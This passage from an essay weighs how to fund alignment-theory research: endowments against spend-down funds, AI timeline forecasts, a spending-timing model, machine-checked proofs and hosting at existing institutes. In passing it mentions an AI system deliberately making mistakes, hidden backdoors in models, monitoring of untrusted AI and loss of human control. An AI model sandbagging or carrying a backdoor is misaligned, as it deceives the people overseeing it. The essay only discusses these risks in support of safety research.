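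An institute can't learn from either method whether any of its schools is right, and many people would look to experiments for that. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, wrote in the discussion of Kidd's grant that theory alone is a poor guide to what to do next, or even to whether it is making progress. She had seen promising lines of theory come to nothing for lack of feedback. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, wanted quick tests on present-day deep learning systems, though he regards those systems as imperfect stand-ins for the AI that people worry about. Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon would hardly have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira answered that Carnot and Shannon must have learned a good deal from the industry around them.

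Both have a point. Carnot studied steam engines, but he didn't have to improve one every six months. An experiment is useful only if the theory could fail it. A strict rule that every theory must pass a test on a current model could instead reward the habit that Jack Cowan disliked at Santa Fe, where people ran a simulation, noticed that it resembled something in nature and treated the resemblance as an explanation. The rule would also exclude work on systems nobody has built yet.

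A looser rule would ask each candidate to describe an observation that would make her give up her main idea. Someone who has proposed a definition of "goal" might say she would abandon it if, given access to both systems' internals, it couldn't distinguish a drone whose goal is to block traffic from one that blocks traffic because its map is wrong. She wouldn't have to run the test immediately, and judges from another school could assess her answer without sharing her assumptions. Some candidates would write a persuasive answer and then forget it, so reviewers should reread that answer before they assess the candidate's work five years later.

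## A permanent institute for a problem with a deadline

A review after five years is useful only if the theorist's question still matters by then. Number theorists can usually assume it will, but alignment theorists need at least some of their answers before companies build the systems those answers are about. Some forecasters now expect such systems in 2027.

Premise 5 in the case for an institute was that the work has enough time to produce useful results. Anyone who funds slow research relies on this to some extent, but the founder of a permanent endowment relies on it most, because the trustees hold back nearly all the money for later.

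### What a permanent fund gives up

Suppose a donor gives $250 million and the investments earn 4% a year after inflation. If the fund is to last for ever, the trustees can spend only the return, which is $10 million a year. That pays for 20 theorists at $500,000 each. If the trustees are willing to use up the capital over *T* years, they can spend a larger fixed amount *A* each year:

*A* = *E* · *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*)

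Here *E* is the gift and *r* is the return after inflation. Banks use the same formula to set mortgage payments, and the institute is like the lender, getting its capital back with interest in equal instalments. It gets $30.8 million a year over ten years, enough for 61 theorists, or $56.2 million a year over five years, enough for 112.

The present value of a future payment is the amount a funder would have to invest today to cover it. By present value, only 32% of a permanent fund's spending falls in its first ten years, and 14% falls after its fiftieth year.

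This delay is harmless if the work will always matter. Suppose instead that each year there is a constant chance *h* that it ceases to matter, perhaps because AI systems have solved the problem, or because people have lost control of them. The share of a permanent fund's spending that comes in time is then

useful share = *r* / (*r* + *h*).

At *h* = 10% this is 4/14, or 29%. The table compares it with funds that spend a fixed amount each year until the money runs out.

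| Yearly chance that the work ceases to matter | Permanent fund | Ten-year fund | Five-year fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 91% | 95% |
| 10% | 29% | 65% | 79% |
| 50% | 7% | 22% | 38% |

The calculation assumes that research has its full value up to some moment and none afterwards, and that the danger is the same every year. But the danger probably rises as AI improves, and some theory would keep part of its value afterwards. A more serious fault is that the calculation treats every dollar of research as equally productive, however much the institute spends at once. That assumption implies that the donor should spend all $250 million on the first day, which would be absurd in a field with so few experienced people.

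A defender of endowments can also reply that unspent capital isn't wasted. After ten years the permanent fund still has $250 million, which the trustees can spend on something else if alignment no longer needs theorists. This reply works if the problem has been solved and the donor's terms allow a new purpose, but not if people have lost control of AI, since the money may then be useless. In every case, the institute has had 20 theorists for ten years when it could have had 61.

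### How much time forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, updated its timelines several times in 2026. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the group's August forecasts, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching it by January 2030 and 80% by 2035.

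By November the group was much more alarmed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with access to such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

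Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI itself had caused most of the acceleration.

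These forecasts call for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but the methods draw on overlapping evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. In August, its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now believes in. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance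 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

A larger panel gave much later dates earlier in the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

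The two groups were partly forecasting different events. The panel defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could automate AI research well before meeting that standard. The panel also answered before METR's assessment appeared, and there was already a sign that its members were underestimating the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

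These forecasts have very different implications for a donor. The panel's medians imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, or about 2% a year. At that rate, two-thirds of a permanent fund's spending would be useful. If the chance is nearer 50% a year, as the November forecasts suggest, the useful share is 7%. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because theorists may still have time after a superhuman AI researcher arrives to advise on what it should do next.

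Governments or companies might also slow AI development to allow more time. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urge one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. A slowdown would make more of an institute's work useful, and the people deciding when to end it would want the kind of principled reasons for confidence that theorists are trying to find.

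### A model of when to spend

Research doesn't become three times as good when its budget triples, so a donor has to weigh the risk of being late against the waste of spending too fast. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of this choice. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over how companies develop AI, or save. A simplified version with research alone has three parts:

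d*M*/d*t* = *r* · *M* − *x*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^η

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) / (1 + e^(−*l*(*R*(*t*) − *R*₀))) d*t*

In the first line, the funder's money *M* grows at the rate *r* and falls by the amount spent, *x*. In the second, spending adds to a stock of research *R*, and an exponent η below 1 means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The third gives the overall probability of success, *U*, by multiplying the probability *p*(*t*) that AGI arrives at time *t* by the probability that things go well given the research done by then, and adding up the results over all dates. The latter probability follows an S-shaped curve as research accumulates, rising slowly at first, steeply near the level *R*₀, and slowly again after that. The constant *l* sets how steep the curve is.

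The full model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose them himself and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and at 8.5% later. Research has η = 0.3, so doubling spending increases the yearly gain by only 23%. Existing research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes, and the model discounts success by 2% for every year of delay.

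With a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard alignment problem, the best plan was to spend about 35% of the money each year during the 2020s. The figure was about 12% for a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, and 5% or 6% for 2050 and a hard problem. The best plan was usually 5–15% better, in relative terms, than spending only the return. In one central case the probability of success was around 32%, so a 10% improvement would add about three percentage points. The gain over spending a constant 4% a year ranged from under 2%, for a hard problem and a late date, to 39%, for a medium problem and an early one.

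In a follow-up that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, Cook found that the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year, close to what the trustees in Princeton pay out. This is weaker support for a permanent endowment than it looks, because Cook was asking about the capital of a whole movement, whose wealthy supporters could keep adding to it. His result for a fixed rate also leaves out the obvious alternative of spending quickly while the danger seems close and slowing down if it passes.

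The guess about diminishing returns is more useful for a single institute. A ten-year fund spends 3.08 times as much each year as a permanent one. With η = 0.3, that produces only 1.4 times as much progress (3.08^0.3 ≈ 1.4), so the ten-year fund achieves as much in its ten years as the permanent fund does in 14. If the institute opened in 2027, the permanent fund would overtake the ten-year fund in about 2041. It would overtake a five-year fund after little more than eight years. But Cook chose η for the whole field, and one institute would probably hit diminishing returns less quickly, which would extend the ten-year fund's lead. If 61 theorists were three times as productive as 20, the lead would last until about 2058.

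The S-shaped curve is a better argument for an endowment than the average results are. Perhaps nobody can solve a hard alignment problem by 2030, whatever they spend, but patient work could solve it by 2050. A donor might then do the most good by planning for AGI in 2050, even if 2030 is more likely. Alignment theory may well follow this curve, since half a definition of "goal" has much less than half the value of a whole one. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this bet on long timelines was worthwhile only occasionally. It required a low chance of success that rose steeply after a few decades of preparation, a low discount rate, and influence that either stayed fairly inexpensive or mattered little. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a similar choice and supports holding money back only when AGI is very unlikely within the decade.

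Some of the model's inputs were soon out of date. The estimate of $4 billion came from assuming that 15% of about $32 billion would go to AI risk. More than half of the $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the model came out. The model also leaves out research by people the funder doesn't pay, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. They also doubted that help from AI would change the results much, an assumption that now looks even weaker.

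### Proofs that nobody has read

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance work on "deep learning and alignment". If it succeeds, a theorist appointed in 2027 would be competing with AI within a year or so. The value of giving her a permanent post would depend mostly on what people can contribute after that.

In mathematics the competition has already started. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems (thezvi, *AI #190*), in 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A mathematician who builds on one of those results is taking a risk until somebody formalizes it or works through it by hand.

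A more famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

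Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one.
- Several independent programs accept the proof.

Computers did most of this, but the first check depended on human experts, who had already put a statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and examined it carefully. Mathematicians have agreed on what the hypothesis says since the nineteenth century.

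Alignment theorists have no such statement. Suppose a machine proves that a certain training method always produces a system with the goal its builders intended. The theorem has to define "goal", and Lean will accept the proof even if that definition is wrong. The company may then release a dangerous system with a certificate attached. The theorem also needs assumptions about training, and Lean can't check whether a real training run satisfies them.

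Still, the Riemann proof should worry anyone planning to pay people for long derivations. An engineer who wants a safety guarantee has to understand the statement and its assumptions, but could manage without understanding the proof. The proof's length may also be a temporary problem. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17 million lines to 76,000 within days. Much of the work a theory institute would have paid for in 2020 may soon cost very little.

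### Resolution

The founders of Sequent, since renamed Resolution, built it around this possibility. Geoffrey Irving leads it, and its other founders, including Daniel Murfet, come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus. Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times that if it can show that AI systems are successfully exploring many lines of research. It expects to spend heavily on computing because its founders think most of its impact will come if automation works very well.

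An endowment of $125 million would support only a small institute. At a 4% annual payout, it would provide $5 million a year, enough to pay for ten theorists. If Resolution hires 60 people, the middle of its planned range, at a total cost of $30 million a year, $125 million would last about four years, not counting computing costs. The founders have set no closing date, but their plan resembles a spend-down fund much more than an endowment.

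The founders also have a theoretical reason for combining theory with automation. A machine can produce far more research than people can check, so its users need ways to reject false progress early, such as experiments and proofs. The founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they admit that their theorems will describe simplified cases and that experiments will always add some confidence.

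They argue for size because researchers in a large institute can quickly fill the gaps in each other's theories. In a training method called debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can find the truth. A game theorist might prove that debate is safe once the players settle into stable strategies, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never produces those strategies. Someone who studies learning has to work out whether it does. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will have six exchanges before it arrives, while people in the same building can have that many in a week.

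Resolution's founders intend to give a handful of research directors wide freedom over topics and hiring, which would keep some variety. They will hire experienced people and don't currently plan to recruit anyone who needs much mentoring. They concede this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers and would like others to create junior posts.

The plan could fail even if the founders raise all the money. They cite a paper by Bowkis and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, on the difficulties of automation. When research depends on judgement, some of an AI system's mistakes are very hard to catch. A misaligned system might also make mistakes on purpose.

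### Whether people will still be needed to judge

If machines soon propose definitions as well as they prove theorems, human theorists will have little left to do, and a permanent institute for them will outlast its purpose. Some evidence supports this view. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

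But those results come from tasks with verifiable answers. Resolution's founders still rate the best human researchers' judgement higher, and point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Alignment theory has few verifiable answers for measuring or training such judgement. This seems the stronger position for now, though it could weaken quickly.

If AI makes research easier to produce, demand for people who can judge it might even increase. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 plausible definitions of "goal" in a month, and a theorist needs two days to find the flaw in each. One theorist would need about nine years to check them. Thirty would need about three months, by which time the system would have produced 3,000 more. If a known theorem ruled out 95% of the candidates automatically, one theorist could check the remaining 50 in 100 days. The AI system would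 therefore make both the theorists and the theorem more valuable.

The people would be hard to replace, because researchers acquire this kind of judgement slowly, from experience and mentors. If Resolution and the AI companies hire those who already have it, somebody else has to train the next group. An institute with long posts could do that, but it would help only if there is time for the training. A doctoral graduate who starts in 2027 may have good judgement by 2033, which is soon enough under the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel but far too late under those of the AI Futures Project.

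### An institute designed to close

A founder who wants to offer long posts but doubts that there are decades to spare could fund them for ten years instead of permanently. At a 4% return, funding one ten-year post at $500,000 a year would cost about $4.1 million up front, compared with $12.5 million to endow it permanently. Ten years is five times the length of the longest grant the Alignment Project usually recommends, and even a theorist who spends the last two years looking for work would have eight years to work on her research question.

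A permanent post would matter little to most candidates. A theorist who expects superhuman AI within ten years has no reason to take a pay cut for a salary guaranteed until 2060. Permanence would matter more to people who expect slow progress, and if an institute attracted mainly those people, its researchers would be biased toward thinking the deadline is far off.

The institute could save some of its money for after the ten years. With $250 million, it could spend $20 million a year, or 8% of the original gift, and have about $130 million left, adjusted for inflation. The trustees could then pay for 32 theorists for another ten years, endow ten permanent posts, or close the institute and give the money away.

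| | Permanent fund | Ten-year fund | $20 million a year, then a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists in the first ten years | 20 | 61 | 40 |
| Spent after two years | $20m | $62m | $40m |
| Years of theorists' work by year ten | 200 | 610 | 400 |
| Capital left after year ten | $250m | None | $130m |

In thezvi's view, a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later. All three funds need time beyond 2027. If AI systems take over AI research at the end of 2028, even the ten-year fund will have spent only a quarter of its money. It may have spent none, because the older institutes took two or three years to open. A donor who expects such an early date would do better to give to groups that already have staff. Resolution had staff from the start because it combined two existing teams. A new institute could save some time by renting offices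 and inviting established theorists for a year before making any long appointments.

The trustees could also reserve the right to spend much faster if they see the deadline approaching. Cook and Corlouer modelled a warning that the deadline is near, which they call a "fire alarm". Spending 20% of the money in the final year increased the model's measure of success by 56%, though a commenter suspected an error in how it valued money spent after the alarm. It is hard to hire people quickly, but by 2028 the institute might be able to buy computing for automated research at short notice and have its own theorists judge the results. The founding documents would have to allow the faster spending, because worry about a deadline doesn't entitle trustees to spend down a permanently restricted endowment.

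If advanced AI arrives around 2050, the ten-year fund would have closed in 2037 and its staff would have dispersed. Much of what they wrote would be about systems that nobody uses any more. Cook guessed that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful in 2050. The permanent fund would still have its 20 theorists, trained and up to date. The third plan is a compromise that does a third less early work than the ten-year fund but keeps enough money to continue if advanced AI arrives later than expected.

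The trustees would need to decide by about the eighth year, to give the staff two years' notice. They should probably leave the decision to people with no job at stake, since 40 theorists whose jobs depend on the answer will tend to conclude, perhaps correctly, that their problem is still open.

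## Placing alignment theory inside an existing institute

A donor could avoid some of the delay in opening a new institute by adding alignment theory to an existing one that already has offices, trustees, a reputation and a steady flow of visitors. It would help if the host already studied something close to the subject.

### What the four institutions do on AI

The Simons Foundation pays for the largest of these efforts, the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. It dates from August 2025, according to Harvard's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025), a notice from a member laboratory. Surya Ganguli of Stanford directs the collaboration, whose 17 members, including Ganguli, work at universities and institutes in the United States, Canada, Europe and Taiwan. They treat a neural network as a complex physical system and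 study how the structure of the data, the design of the network and the process of learning combine to produce abilities such as reasoning. The foundation gives collaborations of this kind up to $2 million a year for four years, including universities' overheads, and may extend them for three more.

The members study how networks learn and how to make them learn better. This isn't alignment theory, and the foundation's announcement doesn't mention alignment. Some of their results could still help, since a theory of why training produces one solution and not another would bear on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. At least two of these physicists, Ganguli and Eva Silverstein, also work on alignment under a separate grant from the Alignment Project.

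The Institute for Advanced Study's *Space for Discovery* (2026) describes AI projects in all four of the institute's schools, but none of these projects is alignment theory. Mathematicians and physicists tested language models as science tutors. Historians held a meeting in June 2025 on software that reads handwritten manuscripts. The sociologist Alondra Nelson studies the mines, data centres and politics behind AI. In April 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind visited for a week to discuss AI in mathematics.

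The Institute for Advanced Study lists the physicist Michael Winer as a Member who studied the physics of glasses and its connections to deep learning. While there, he was also affiliated with the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His *Curriculum Vitae* dates the Princeton post to 2024–2025 and lists ARC as his current employer.

A physicist whom Winer invited to ARC explains the work in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Suppose a company tests a system on *n* random inputs and sees no catastrophe. It can then be 95% confident that the rate of catastrophe is below about 3/*n*. Three million tests would show that the rate is below one in a million, which isn't good enough for a system that billions of people use for years. To show a rate below 10⁻³⁰, the company would need about 3 × 10³⁰ tests. ARC's researchers hope to get such guarantees by understanding the network instead.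 If a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, and the three are independent, the combined probability is below

10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

The hard part is making the three conditions independent, because if one cause can bring about all three, the guarantee falls back to 10⁻¹⁰. This problem is part of alignment theory, and a statistical physicist can contribute to it almost immediately, as the visitor did during a two-week stay.

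At Perimeter, Roger Melko's group has long used neural networks to study quantum matter. Marcela Carena's interest in the "black box" of AI sounds closer to the Simons Collaboration's work than to alignment. At the Santa Fe Institute, Melanie Mitchell compares how people and AI systems form concepts and analogies. Her work helps show what a system has learned, which an alignment theorist would want to know, but it is research on intelligence, not on making systems do what people intend.

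### The Simons Institute in Berkeley

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing has done more on alignment than any of the four, although only for short periods. It belongs to the University of California, Berkeley, and is separate from the Simons Foundation, which paid to found it in 2012. The institute brings theoretical computer scientists to Berkeley, usually for a semester, to work on a topic that other researchers have proposed.

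In April 2025 the institute held a five-day workshop on safety guarantees for large language models with IVADO, an AI research consortium based in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio co-organised it. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists theoretical frameworks for alignment and Bayesian approaches to safety among the topics. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Irving and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser discussed provable guarantees, and that other speakers adapted methods from cryptography to rule out hidden backdoors in a model. Georgios Piliouras spoke on efficient debate games. These talks were alignment theory or close to it. Others, such as Ethan Perez's on monitoring untrusted AI systems and Gauthier Gidel's on adversarial training, were nearer to engineering.

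IVADO paid for 32 professors and students to come from Canada and described their enthusiasm in its report. As a sponsor, it had reason to be pleased, and it didn't report whether any of them later changed what they work on. Still, the institute gathers the right people. The Alignment Project has been looking for experts in complexity theory who are new to safety, according to an invitation in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users.

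The Simons Institute isn't a long-term home for any subject. Its fall 2026 programmes include one on spectral theory (Simons Institute, 2025), and *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027* (Simons Institute, 2026) advertises another on symmetry in efficient computation. A theorist who became interested in alignment at the workshop would have had to continue somewhere else.

### What a chair costs, and who pays the rest

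A donor who wants to provide permanent funding could endow a professorship. The Perimeter Institute lists eight named chairs, with gifts from C$1 million for a visiting chair to C$5 million. At the Princeton spending rate of 4.84%, C$5 million yields C$242,000 a year, which would pay a professor well but leave little for anything else. Perimeter has 27 research faculty and spent C$36.0 million in the year to July 2024, or about C$1.3 million per faculty member. That spending also covers postdoctoral researchers, students, visitors and public outreach. The chair would cover less than a fifth of the C$1.3 million, and most of the rest would have to come from governments and Perimeter's own investments.

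Perimeter marks only three of the eight gifts as endowments, so some of the others may not be permanent capital. C$5 million spent over ten years would provide C$500,000 a year.

A donor can name a chair for much less than it costs to employ and support its holder. This helps a donor with limited money, but only if the host wants the field enough to pay the difference. Covering the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for one alignment theorist would take a gift of about $10.3 million. Existing donors sometimes choose the field. For example, the Institute for Advanced Study is creating a professorship in the theory of computing with a gift from John Overdeck, who chairs its board. A donor without such a position would first have to persuade the faculty.

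### Collaborations and visitors

A collaboration costs less because its members already have salaries. If the 17 members of Ganguli's collaboration split the maximum of $2 million a year equally, each would receive about $118,000, enough for perhaps one postdoctoral researcher and some travel. The main benefit may be that people in different departments work on the same questions and meet regularly. When the money ends, the professors keep their jobs and can continue the work, but the postdoctoral researchers need new jobs.

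Alignment theorists could apply for a Simons Collaboration. The Simons Foundation says these projects may address questions "both concrete and conceptual", so the question of what a goal is could qualify. They would face strong competition, because the foundation made only three new awards in 2025, two of them for projects on black holes and quantum field theory.

The Institute for Advanced Study has already tried a visitors' programme in a neighbouring subject, theoretical machine learning. According to the Institute, the programme began in the fall of 2017 and was to run for three years. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist from nearby Princeton University, led it. *Establishing a Theoretical Understanding of Machine Learning* reports that Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave $2 million. The programme ended with a special year that had 18 Members in each term, according to the Institute's *Special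 Year on Optimization, Statistics, and Theoretical Machine Learning*. Even if the whole $2 million had gone to that year, it would have provided only $111,000 for each place, so the Institute, the visitors' universities or other donors must have paid a good part of the cost.

Ganguli and Yann LeCun, both now members of the Simons Collaboration, spoke at the Institute for Advanced Study's *Workshop on Theory of Deep Learning* in October 2019. Both were already prominent in the field, so their later membership is little evidence that the programme helped to form it. The programme does show that an institute can bring in a new subject for three years without hiring a permanent professor, and that the institute can drop it when the grant runs out.

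The table compares what $10 million would buy, using the earlier estimate of $100,000 for a half-year visit.

| Form | What $10 million buys | Time before work starts | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed chair | $484,000 a year, or about one theorist | Often a year or more, to find the right person | The post, permanently |
| Collaboration | Five years at the maximum Simons rate, for about 17 research groups | Short, if the members already work on the subject | The members' university posts |
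| Visitors | 100 half-year visits over five years | About 14 months on Berkeley's timetable | Whatever the visitors continue at home |

The Simons Institute in Berkeley is already open, but a new programme there takes more than a year to start. Kannan (2026), in *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, asked for proposals by 15 June 2026 for programmes in fall 2027 or later. The institute's new short intensive format has the same deadline. Individual fellows for spring 2027 had to apply by 1 April 2026, about nine months ahead. Iliad, which runs mathematical programmes for alignment without a large host, accepted applications for a November course until 28 September (Iliad 2026). A donor who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would therefore save little time by going to a famous institute, unless its director has money for visitors who can come at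 once.

### Elegant mathematics and relevant mathematics

A theorist at a mathematics institute may have to choose between proving a beautiful theorem about an idealised agent and a clumsy one about networks that companies train. The mathematicians around her can more easily appreciate the beautiful theorem, and some of them will write her references. Over ten years, she could move towards problems that her colleagues admire but have little to do with AI.

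A host institute's mathematicians could have the right skills and still choose the wrong problems. The evidence for this worry is indirect, because nobody has compared alignment theorists inside mathematics institutes with those outside. A visitor to the Alignment Research Center found the daily work there much like that of an academic computer science group, with regular meetings and hard combinatorics problems on a whiteboard. But the researchers chose those problems because they thought the answers would help with alignment.

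Winer's two affiliations suggest a remedy. A host could pay a theorist's salary and provide colleagues, while an alignment group helps choose her questions. ARC usually tries out new researchers on a ten-week visit before hiring them, and a host could test a joint appointment the same way. The theorist would have to satisfy both the host and the alignment group, which could be awkward if they disagreed about her work.

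The Simons Foundation has faced a similar problem with scientific software, which universities need but don't always reward. To create a long-term career path for people who write such software, it pays for research professorships in existing departments. Its second call attracted 13 letters of intent, and six went forward to full proposals. The professorships are too new to show whether this approach works. An equivalent award for alignment theory could require each department to say in advance how it would judge the professor.

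Mathematicians' taste for understanding could also be useful. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist and professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, worries that AI may deprive mathematicians of the direct experience of understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A department that shares his concern would insist on understanding what a machine's safety theorem meant, even if a computer had checked the proof.

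### Whether a host would want the field

*Space for Discovery* praises the Institute for Advanced Study as a place to "think freely without aim". An alignment group would have a definite aim, so professors might regard it as an applied project that belongs elsewhere.

The same publication also celebrates a project with a practical aim. In the 1940s John von Neumann invited sixteen experts in meteorology to a conference at the Institute, hoping to use his new electronic computer to make the first successful numerical weather forecasts. The conference led to a Meteorological Group, which developed mathematics that climate scientists still use. So the Institute has accepted a set goal before, but von Neumann was already one of its most eminent professors and wanted the work done. The subject also found its lasting home elsewhere. Joseph Smagorinsky, who joined the group in 1950 as a doctoral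 student, later founded the laboratory near Princeton that is now part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

The Simons Foundation also funds research with a practical purpose. Its programme on solar radiation management (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) pays scientists to fill gaps in the basic knowledge relevant to the idea. The foundation's steering committee chose five more proposals in 2025. The programme is a close parallel to alignment theory because both address fundamental questions in response to a danger to the world.

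A host institute might accept the goal of alignment research but doubt the danger that motivates it. In a public debate in Toronto in 2023, LeCun and Mitchell argued against the claim that AI research poses an existential threat. Their opinions don't bind the Simons Collaboration or the Santa Fe Institute, and an alignment group would gain from informed critics nearby. But the group may find it hard to get new posts if its best-known colleagues think its central problem is exaggerated.

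Alignment theorists could avoid some of this resistance by describing their work in milder terms. The Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences (PIMS) has made mathematics and AI its theme for 2026–27, with money from a Simons Foundation grant. PIMS wants the research to make AI systems more "reliable, transparent, efficient, and trustworthy". Alignment proposals would fit that description, but so would proposals to reduce the cost of running a chatbot. A donor who uses such a broad label should name the alignment questions in the gift agreement.

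### Open publication

Researchers at all these institutions normally publish what they find. The scholars who tested AI tutors in Princeton put their models, data and evaluations online for anyone to use, and the Berkeley workshop's recordings are public. This is usually good for science, but some alignment results might help companies build more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them.

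Alignment research has sped up AI development in at least one clear case, although that work was experimental. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour. This was a step towards systems that do what people want, as they intended, but it also became one of the methods that made ChatGPT a successful product and intensified the competition between AI companies. Alignment theory has no comparable case so far, and it is hard to see how the FairBot proof could speed up AI development. The risk is greater for theories of learning. The Simons Collaboration hopes to "understand and improve" large networks, and a theorist who could predict which goal a training method produces would also be showing companies how to train more effective agents.

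Secrecy makes research harder to evaluate, as MIRI found in 2016 when outside reviewers judged the organization without seeing its work on logical induction. Confidential work would be even harder to defend at a host whose professors expect to read a colleague's papers before they vote on her appointment. With 200 visitors a year, the host would also struggle to keep the work secret for long.

Some open institutes already allow exceptions for confidential work. The Santa Fe Institute lets its researchers agree terms, including non-disclosure, with outside organisations that want to work with them on a specific project. Those terms protect a company's interests rather than the public's, but they show that an institute can allow confidentiality in a few cases and still do open research. An alignment group could publish by default and let any member ask for a delay of, say, 60 days, while two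 or three people from outside the group assess whether the result is dangerous. These reviewers would sometimes be wrong, because nobody can reliably tell which theorems will help to build more capable AI.

### Access to models

A theorist in Princeton or Waterloo may still be able to use the most advanced AI systems despite working far from the companies that train them. In October 2025 Google announced an initiative for AI in mathematics, with the Institute for Advanced Study and the Berkeley institute among its first five partners. In *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*, Kohli and Rives (2025) promise the partners funding and access to several Google DeepMind systems, including AlphaProof, which completes formal proofs. An institute's reputation can evidently help it get access that a new group would not.

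This access is for solving mathematical problems, though, not for studying the systems' safety. A mathematician can use a proof system without knowing how it works, but someone testing a definition of "goal" may need the network's internal values, its training data and copies saved at different stages of training. Companies guard these closely for their best models.

Openly released models fill part of the gap. The tutoring project in Princeton retrained models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. ARC's visitor thought an advantage of its research was that it could be tested on small toy problems, and a theorist can run those tests without any company's permission. It is harder for her to find out whether a result about small networks also holds for the largest ones. Under OpenAI's division of labour, its own staff do that kind of work.

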